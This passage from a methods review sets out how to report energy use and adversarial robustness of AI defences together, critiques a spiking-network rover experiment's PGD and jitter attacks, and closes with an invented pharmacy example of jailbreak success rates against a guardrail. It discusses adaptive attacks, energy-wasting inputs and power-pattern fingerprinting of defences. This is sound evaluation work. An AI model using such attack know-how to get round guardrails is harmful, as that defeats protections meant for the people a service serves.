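The second draft, *Benchmarking Terminology for Large Language Model Serving* (Gaikwad, 2026), defines three boundaries for performance tests of language models but does not cover energy. The narrowest boundary contains only the software that runs the model. The next adds input checks, output filters and other safety mechanisms, and the widest also includes an agent's tools. Under the proposed rules, testers must state which boundary they used and must not directly compare results from different ones. Applied to energy, the same rule would prevent the common mistake of comparing one company's bare model with another's complete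 service. The draft dates from January 2026 and was due to expire in July.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties concerning both energy use and adversarial robustness, but mostly on different developers. It has strict rules for high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, and separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots. The Act classes the most capable general-purpose models as having "systemic risk", and presumes that a model is among them if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations.

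| Kind of AI | Robustness and cybersecurity | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk system | An appropriate level of both, including protection against poisoned data and adversarial examples (Article 15) | No energy figure, only a description of the computing resources used in development |
| General-purpose model | No specific duty | Known or estimated energy consumption (Annex XI) |
| General-purpose model with systemic risk | Adversarial testing and cybersecurity (Article 55) | Known or estimated energy consumption (Annex XI) |

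Models with systemic risk therefore fall under both sets of duties. Their developers must describe the adversarial testing and the energy consumption in the same technical file. They provide this file to regulators on request, not to the public, and may estimate the energy from the amount of computation. The two entries also do not have to describe the same version of the model. For example, a developer could report the energy used to train the model and the attack results for a finished service with guardrails, and the file would not show how much energy the guardrails use.

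Responsibility can also be split between companies. If a firm builds a recruitment tool on another company's general-purpose model, the firm must make the tool robust, while the model's developer must document the model's energy use. The developer doesn't have to give the firm the energy figure. Developers of free, open-source models don't have to document energy use unless the model has systemic risk.

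A company that breaches the robustness duty or its other obligations for high-risk systems can face a fine of €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, as Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026) note in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*. They add that the Act doesn't explain how to audit robustness in practice. Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of robustness but doesn't set a number or specify which attacks to test or how much computing power to give the attacker.

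In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, to postpone the high-risk rules, which had been due to start applying in August 2026. Under the proposal, they would start applying no later than December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, and August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The proposal doesn't postpone the energy documentation that developers of new general-purpose models have had to keep since August 2025. It would delay the robustness duty for high-risk systems but wouldn't require an energy figure for them.

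### Why the two efforts stayed apart

Energy tests need access to hardware, which creates several practical obstacles. Tschand and colleagues explain that cloud companies often don't want to reveal how their networks are laid out, and that shared facilities may meter several machines together. They left out mobile phones because connecting one to an external power supply changes how it operates. Goel and colleagues wanted to test as many models as possible with limited time and money. They took candidates from a public ranking and skipped any that failed to run. Installing a power meter for each model would have slowed them down a great deal.

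Attacks go out of date faster than ordinary test inputs. MLCommons plans to update its jailbreak benchmark regularly to include new attacks, and keeps the attack prompts private. Energy researchers, however, benefit from keeping the same task for years to see progress. Tschand and colleagues could report a more than 100-fold improvement in energy efficiency for some language models because the tasks stayed comparable between rounds. Owotogbe and colleagues write that robustness tests can need so much computation that auditors have to limit them, and that changes to a model or its data can make old results unreliable.

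These obstacles would make a joint test difficult, but few people have even tried one, probably in part because different people measure energy and robustness. MLCommons' *Better AI for Everyone* lists the Power group under MLPerf and the AI Risk & Reliability group, which runs the jailbreak tests, as a separate branch. *MLPerf Power* and *AILuminate Security* have no authors in common, even though Nvidia and Google employees worked on both. The separation also appears outside MLCommons. *Greening AI-enabled Systems with Software Engineering* (Cruz, Martínez-Fernández and colleagues, 2025) reports on a workshop where 29 participants drew up a research agenda for sustainable AI. It mentions security as something to weigh against energy, but none of the agenda's five focus areas is about security.

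Commercial incentives may also discourage companies from reporting energy use and robustness together. Hardware companies use MLPerf to advertise their machines, and a guardrail would make a machine look slower and less efficient than a competitor's without one. Model developers have a similar reason not to publish a defence's energy use beside its jailbreak results. Unless a benchmark or customer requires both numbers from everyone, the first company to report them would risk looking worse than rivals that report only one.

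## A protocol for reporting both

A company willing to publish both energy use and adversarial robustness can take most of its method from two reviews. Dang, Alfatemi and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems*, survey the security of models trained jointly by many devices, such as phones that learn from their own data and send updates to a server. They want researchers to report attack success, ordinary accuracy, latency, memory and energy for the same system. Rojahn and Grum, who reviewed 103 studies of AI's environmental impact, go into more detail on measuring energy.

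Existing software doesn't make this easy. Dang and colleagues compare six open-source tools for testing jointly trained models. The only one that reports joules has limited support for attacks, and the three with full sets of attacks don't report energy.

The table sets out a nine-step protocol. Steps, or parts of steps, marked "Synthesis" combine findings from energy and security research, but no published work recommends them.

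| Step | Error it prevents | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Fix the task, threat model and energy boundary | Picking the attack or boundary that flatters the defence | Dang and colleagues; Rojahn and Grum |
| 2. Measure an undefended baseline on the same hardware | Mistaking a change of machine for an effect of the defence | Rojahn and Grum |
| 3. Freeze the defended system, then attack it adaptively at several budgets | Mistaking a weak attack for a strong defence | Tramèr and colleagues on adaptive attacks; Dang and colleagues on varying the attack; synthesis on freezing |
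| 4. Measure energy on that same system for ordinary and hostile inputs | Missing attacks that waste energy | Synthesis |
| 5. Separate training from inference energy and state the expected number of queries | Hiding the training energy or spreading it over too many queries | Rojahn and Grum on units; synthesis on the number of queries |
| 6. Report accuracy and refusals on ordinary inputs | Rewarding a system that refuses everything | Dang and colleagues on accuracy; Wang and colleagues on refusals |
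| 7. Repeat the runs and give the uncertainty | Mistaking noise for a difference | Rojahn and Grum |
| 8. Compare with another use of the same energy | Crediting a defence with what any extra computation would achieve | Synthesis, extending Rojahn and Grum |
| 9. Publish every column and the Pareto front before any single score | Hiding a bad result inside a ratio | Dang and colleagues; Vassilev and colleagues |

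### Decisions to make before measuring

Dang and colleagues want every energy figure reported with a clear boundary, so that readers know whether it covers users' devices, the server, any encryption hardware and the network between them. Otherwise a defence can seem to save energy by moving work elsewhere. If a phone app sends its security check to a server, the phone might use 2 J less per photograph while the server and network use 4 J more.

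Rojahn and Grum suggest reporting energy per training run, per inference, or per task completed to a set accuracy and delay. A completed task is the best unit for an agent, because a defence could reduce the energy used by each model call but increase the number of calls the agent needs.

Testers should also say whether they subtract idle power, as *Benchmarking Keyword Spotting Efficiency on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2018) does for small speech-recognition models, and publish the idle figure either way.

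*NAVIR* (2026) shows how much subtracting idle energy can change a result. Its researchers ran a speech-recognition model on a Raspberry Pi, a small low-cost computer, fitted with an Akida AKD1000 chip. In five minutes the system used 462 milliwatt-hours, of which 390 was idle energy. Each inference used 59 millijoules without idle energy, or 381 with it. The Pi's own processor used 4.9 times as much energy per inference as the chip after idle energy was subtracted, but only about 1.6 times as much with it included. Readers can work out both ratios because *NAVIR* gives the idle figure and the speed.

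Testers should write these choices down before they see any results. In the earlier small-filter example, the same 3 J was 7% or 14% of the total, depending on the boundary. A seller who chose the boundary after seeing the results would naturally report the lower figure.

The undefended baseline has to run on the same machine as the defended model, with the same software, numerical precision, batch size and traffic. Alternating defended and undefended runs is better than doing all the undefended runs first, because a machine's fans speed up as it warms, so the later runs would use more energy. The problem with Losada and colleagues' test of a poisoning defence was that it had no baseline.

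Joules measured on one machine are a poor guide to the joules another will use, and the same is often true of the percentage a defence adds. Rojahn and Grum propose round-robin studies, in which several laboratories measure the same workload on their own equipment, and want limits on how much readings from different meters may differ. If a defence adds 9%, 10% and 12% in three laboratories, a buyer can plan for about 10%, but if it adds 2% in one and 30% in another, the buyer needs to measure the increase on the machine that will run the model. The laboratories wouldn't all have to repeat the attacks, provided they ran the same model at the same numerical precision.

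### Attacks and energy readings on one system

Freezing the system means recording the exact weights, guardrail settings and limits on answer length, and changing none of them until every test is done. Suppose a strict guardrail setting lets through 3% of attacks but blocks 9% of honest customers, while a loose one lets through 12% of attacks and blocks 1% of honest customers. A company that tested attacks on the strict setting and customers on the loose one could publish 3% and 1%, although no version of its product achieves both.

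The attackers should know how the defence works, and the testers should report the attackers' success at several budgets, such as 1, 10 and 100 attempts. Dang and colleagues similarly recommend that testers of jointly trained models vary the share of malicious participants to find the point at which the defence breaks down.

Energy use needs to be measured on at least three sets of inputs: ordinary ones, attempts to make the model misbehave, and attempts to waste energy. Combining the last two would hide both effects, because blocking a jailbreak reduces energy use while energy-latency attacks increase it. Reporting each set separately also lets an operator calculate the expected energy use for any mix of traffic.

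Testers need to repeat any workload that is too short for the sensor, as the researchers did in *The SpiNNaker2 chip* (2026).

Publishing energy figures could also help attackers recognise a defence by its power pattern, which Losada and colleagues advise network designers to mask. But an average over thousands of queries reveals far less than a trace showing the power at each millisecond, so a company can publish the averages and show the traces only to auditors. This won't stop an attacker who can attach a meter to the device, but the designer could add dummy computation so that blocked and accepted inputs draw the same power. The defended system's total should include the energy used by this computation.

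### Side effects, uncertainty and alternatives

If developers publish the extra training energy in kilowatt-hours beside the expected number of queries, readers can recalculate the extra training energy per query for their own use. A hospital that expects a hundredth as many queries will get a figure a hundred times higher.

The table of attack results should also include accuracy and refusals on ordinary inputs, because otherwise a chatbot that refused every question would rank best.

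Rojahn and Grum consider uncertainty figures mandatory, covering both the measuring tool's error and the variation between runs. A meter that always reads 5% too high hardly affects a comparison on one machine, but a comparison with another laboratory's energy measurements would be off by 5%, and repeating the runs would not correct it. For the attacks, Dang and colleagues recommend publishing the random seeds, the starting numbers that let others reproduce the same random choices.

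Rojahn and Grum suggest comparing a system with its predecessor, with the best available alternative and with a method that uses no AI. The most useful comparison for a defence is often with another use of the same energy, such as a larger model, longer reasoning or a simpler defence. The owner of the camera at the remote fence might compare a five-network vote with an infrared motion sensor, which a printed pattern wouldn't fool.

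A company could still game a protocol like this by tuning its defence to the published attacks. Testing by an outside team with unpublished attacks would make that harder. The results should also carry a date, because Dang and colleagues think robustness should be rechecked throughout a system's life.

### Kaczmarek's experiment

Kaczmarek's rover experiment already follows much of this protocol. It used a spiking network, whose artificial neurons exchange brief pulses called spikes, to check the rover's sensor readings for faults. The network ran on an Akida AKD1000, the same type of chip as in *NAVIR*. This chip uses less energy when there are fewer spikes.

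Kaczmarek added three defences one at a time:

- **Input:** The ordinary method turns a stronger signal into more frequent spikes. The defence instead keeps probabilities for several possible spike patterns and updates them as data arrives, so a small shift in timing changes the probabilities only slightly.
- **Neurons:** Each neuron becomes harder to trigger just after it has fired, which damps sudden bursts of spikes.
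- **Connections:** The network keeps learning while in use. The defence slows the learning at any connection whose strength has been changing erratically.

One attack used PGD to alter the input current. The other, called temporal jitter, shifted the spikes by random amounts of up to 3 milliseconds.

| Defences | F1 without attack | ASR, PGD | ASR, jitter | Energy per inference | Spike activity |
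|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.86 | 82.1% | 75.8% | 48.2 ± 1.5 µJ | 1.00 |
| Input | 0.85 | 45.9% | 35.0% | 51.4 ± 1.8 µJ | 1.08 |
| Input and neurons | 0.86 | 32.1% | 30.2% | 49.8 ± 1.6 µJ | 1.02 |
| All three | 0.87 | 18.7% | 25.1% | 45.1 ± 0.9 µJ | 0.94 |

The experiment has several strengths. Kaczmarek ran all four versions on the same hardware and added the defences one at a time, which showed that they affect energy use differently. The input defence raised it by 6.6%, while the connection defence lowered it by 9.4%. A test of the complete package alone would have shown only the overall saving of 6.4%. Kaczmarek also published the chip's clock speed, the software version, the batch size and the main attack settings.

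Random variation is unlikely to explain the saving. The ± figures are standard deviations over ten runs. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the saving is about 1.9 to 4.3 microjoules, or 4% to 9% of the baseline.

### What the energy figures leave out

The measurement boundary is a bigger problem. Kaczmarek read the power from sensors on the chip's development board, but a desktop computer fed the data to the chip. That computer also did the encoding for the input defence, which took an extra 0.08 milliseconds per inference. The board's sensors didn't measure the energy the desktop used for this work.

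All three defences together save 3.1 microjoules on the board. The desktop computer would cancel that saving if its power rose by 39 milliwatts during the extra 0.08 milliseconds. If it rose by 5 W, which is plausible for a busy desktop processor, the encoding would use 400 microjoules, about eight times as much as the whole inference on the chip. A rover's processor would probably use less power, but it would still have to do the encoding.

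The published timings leave some doubt about the size of this overhead. The extra 0.08 milliseconds appears when only the input defence is on and disappears when Kaczmarek adds the other two, even though the input defence should still be running. Kaczmarek doesn't explain why.

Idle power could also change the result. *See the power number*, a guide from the chip's maker, BrainChip, lists the board's idle power as about 905 milliwatts. Over a 1.1-millisecond inference, that is about 1,000 microjoules, 20 times Kaczmarek's total. The published figures must therefore leave out idle energy. Kaczmarek describes the saving as "dynamic energy" in the conclusion, but the results table doesn't include that label.

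Other measurements of the same chip fit this explanation. *Energy efficiency analysis of Spiking Neural Networks for space applications* (2025) reports 630 to 1,380 microjoules per image and inference times of 0.66 to 1.41 milliseconds. Dividing energy by time gives 0.95 to 0.98 W, slightly above the idle level that BrainChip lists, so these figures almost certainly include idle energy.

With idle energy included, a saving of 3.1 microjoules is only 0.3% of the total, assuming inference takes the same time with and without the defences. Kaczmarek measured an average of 1.1 milliseconds without them and 1.2 with them. If that difference is real, the extra idle energy outweighs the saving and total energy rises by about 8%. But the difference is within the measurement error, so these results don't show whether the defences raise or lower the board's total energy use.

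The rover's battery supplies the idle power too, so a designer needs the figures with and without it.

The sensors took a reading every millisecond, about once per inference. BrainChip warns that a single inference is too brief for a meaningful reading, and its own example uses a batch of ten images. Kaczmarek divided the energy by the number of inputs processed, which works well over a long run, but didn't report how many inputs each run contained.

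It is also unclear whether the attacks and the energy readings used exactly the same system. Kaczmarek describes "leaky" neurons, which gradually lose their charge between spikes, but according to *Energy efficiency analysis of Spiking Neural Networks for space applications*, the AKD1000 doesn't support them. Part of the network may have run on the desktop computer, or the chip may have run a simplified version. PGD also needs gradients, which probably came from a software copy of the network. A sentence stating where each part ran would clear this up.

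### How hard the attackers tried

Kaczmarek describes no attack designed to get round the three defences. PGD was run with full knowledge of the model, but such an attack can still be badly suited to the defence. An attacker who knew about the connection defence, for example, might try to corrupt the learning slowly enough that no connection seemed erratic.

Spiking networks need particular care because a neuron's output jumps from 0 to 1 when it fires, so the gradient that PGD would follow is zero almost everywhere. Researchers replace it with a smooth approximation called a surrogate gradient. *Attacking the Spike* (2022) compared seven of these and found that the choice "hugely impacts" how well attacks work, and that no single choice was worst across experiments.

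Later attacks try several surrogate gradients or adapt them to the target. *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks Through Conversion* (2023) combines several in one attack, and *Towards Effective and Sparse Adversarial Attack on Spiking Neural Networks* (2025) adjusts the surrogate gradient to each neuron's state. Kaczmarek followed "standard surrogate-gradient practice" and doesn't report trying alternatives. An attack success rate of 18.7% is therefore a lower bound, and a better-chosen gradient might achieve a considerably higher rate.

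The defences could also have weakened the attack by accident. *Quantifying How Training Gradient Sparsity Affect Spiking Neural Network Accuracy And Robustness* (2025) found that some undefended spiking networks resist gradient attacks about as well as networks with several leading defences, apparently because most of their gradients are zero. Its researchers checked that gradient masking wasn't the cause. Kaczmarek's defences reduce spike activity and may also leave fewer nonzero gradients, so the experiment needs the same check.

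Kaczmarek tested several attack strengths, which is good practice. With all three defences on, PGD's success rate rose from 5.1% at an ε of 0.05 to 18.7% at 0.10 and 35.4% at 0.15. But every attack used ten steps of 0.01. If the attack started from the original input, it couldn't change any value by more than 0.10, so the results at 0.10 and 0.15 should be identical. It may have started from random points, which would allow larger changes. Either way, ten steps is few, and a test with 100 or 1,000 would show whether the success rate had levelled off.

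The jitter attack was weaker still, because it chose its delays at random. A real attacker would look for the most damaging ones, as in the spike-retiming attacks of *Time Is All It Takes* (2026).

Kaczmarek gives only one energy figure for each version of the model and doesn't report energy under attack separately. The paper argues that the defences stop the chip from wasting energy on "malicious noise", but only measuring energy use on attacked inputs could confirm this. An attacker could also try to waste energy by causing as many spikes as possible. Kaczmarek acknowledges that physical attacks, such as dazzling a sensor, might produce different spike patterns and change the energy use.

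The experiment also lacks a comparison with another defence. Adversarial training would be a natural choice, since it needn't add any energy per inference. Another option would be to turn off learning while the rover is in use, which would stop attackers from corrupting the model through its learning and might save more energy than slowing the learning down. Measuring the energy of learning on this chip may take extra equipment. *Few-Shot Transfer Learning for Individualized Braking Intent Detection on Neuromorphic Hardware* (2024) states that BrainChip's software at the time reported power for inference but not for training.

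A fairly small follow-up could answer most of these questions. It would measure the desktop computer and the board together, run PGD for more steps with several surrogate gradients, and record energy separately for ordinary and attacked inputs.

### A minimum version for small laboratories

The full protocol takes a lot of an expert's time, mainly to design adaptive attacks. However, anyone who claims that a defence works should already be running such attacks, and measuring energy adds little work. Five 10-minute runs with the defence on and five with it off take 100 minutes. A machine that draws 300 W would use 0.5 kWh in that time, which costs about 8 cents at $0.15 per kWh.

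A small laboratory could reduce the protocol to the following:

- one machine, with a plug-in meter that covers all of it
- the same model with and without the defence, in alternate runs
- one standard public attack and one adaptive attack, each at two budgets
- accuracy or refusals on ordinary inputs
- energy on ordinary inputs and on one set of inputs written to waste energy

With 200 attacked inputs, a success rate near 50% has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. This sample is large enough to distinguish a defence that stops most attacks from one that stops few, but too small to rank two similar defences.

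To see which part of the machine uses the energy, researchers can add a software estimator. Rojahn and Grum recommend checking the estimator against a direct measurement, such as a smart plug, and reporting the difference between the two. They cite errors of up to 40–60% for uncorrected estimates on mixed workloads, and work suggesting that calibration can reduce the error to below 10%.

When no meter is available, Dang and colleagues recommend reporting latency and the amount of data sent as rough proxies for energy. Researchers should clearly label them as proxies, because energy can change while latency stays the same. Spike counts are also an unreliable substitute. *Energy efficiency analysis of Spiking Neural Networks for space applications* compares two networks and estimates that the one with about 10% fewer spikes needed about 45% more energy, because its neurons had more connections.

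A small laboratory can leave out tests at other sites and the comparison with another use of the same energy. It should still report the undefended baseline, the boundary and the results on ordinary inputs, because readers can't interpret the rest without them.

### A completed report

Suppose an online pharmacy uses a language model to answer questions about medicines, and some people try to get instructions from it for making illegal drugs. The pharmacy is considering a guardrail. It also tests a simple safety instruction in the prompt and a larger model that uses about as much energy as the guardrail and the original model together. All the entries below are invented.

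| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Task | Answer one customer's question |
| Threat model | Attackers know how each defence works but can't see the weights; up to 100 attempts per forbidden request |
| Successful attack | Usable instructions, as judged by two people |
| Energy boundary | Whole server at the wall, including idle power; no cooling or network |
| Hardware and load | One server with one GPU, 16 questions at a time |
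| Frozen settings | Model weights, guardrail threshold and a limit of 1,000 tokens per answer |
| Energy tests | Ten 10-minute runs per system, in alternating order |
| Attack tests | 500 forbidden requests, with attacks adapted to each system |
| Expected use | 20 million questions before the guardrail needs retraining |

The ± figures in the results are 95% margins of error. They are below half a percentage point for refusals and about two points for correct answers.

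| Result | No defence | Safety instruction | Guardrail | Larger model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy per ordinary question | 900 ± 15 J | 910 ± 15 J | 990 ± 16 J | 1,000 ± 17 J |
| Energy per jailbreak attempt | 850 ± 20 J | 620 ± 20 J | 330 ± 15 J | 940 ± 22 J |
| Energy per question written to waste energy | 2,700 ± 60 J | 2,710 ± 60 J | 2,840 ± 65 J | 3,000 ± 70 J |
| Extra training energy | None | None | 60 kWh | None |
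| ASR after 1 attempt | 12 ± 3% | 6 ± 2% | 1 ± 1% | 11 ± 3% |
| ASR after 10 attempts | 38 ± 4% | 25 ± 4% | 4 ± 2% | 36 ± 4% |
| ASR after 100 attempts | 71 ± 4% | 58 ± 4% | 15 ± 3% | 69 ± 4% |
| Ordinary questions refused | 1.0% | 2.6% | 1.8% | 0.9% |
| Ordinary questions answered correctly | 84% | 82% | 84% | 88% |

Spread over 20 million questions, training the guardrail adds 10.8 J per question, bringing the total to about 1,001 J, 11% more than with no defence. The larger model uses almost the same energy but barely reduces the attack success rate, so the guardrail is a far better use of that energy against jailbreaks. If the pharmacy had measured energy only on jailbreak attempts, the guardrail would have seemed to cut energy use by 61%.

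If the pharmacy considers only energy per ordinary question, including training, and the attack success rate after 100 attempts, the larger model isn't on the Pareto front because the safety instruction uses less energy and stops more attacks. If the pharmacy also considers correct answers, the larger model is on the front because it answers the most questions correctly.

The most relevant row depends on how the service works. If the pharmacy closes an account after ten forbidden requests, an attacker with one account has about a 4% chance of getting past the guardrail. If an attacker can open a new account in a minute, the 15% figure is more realistic.
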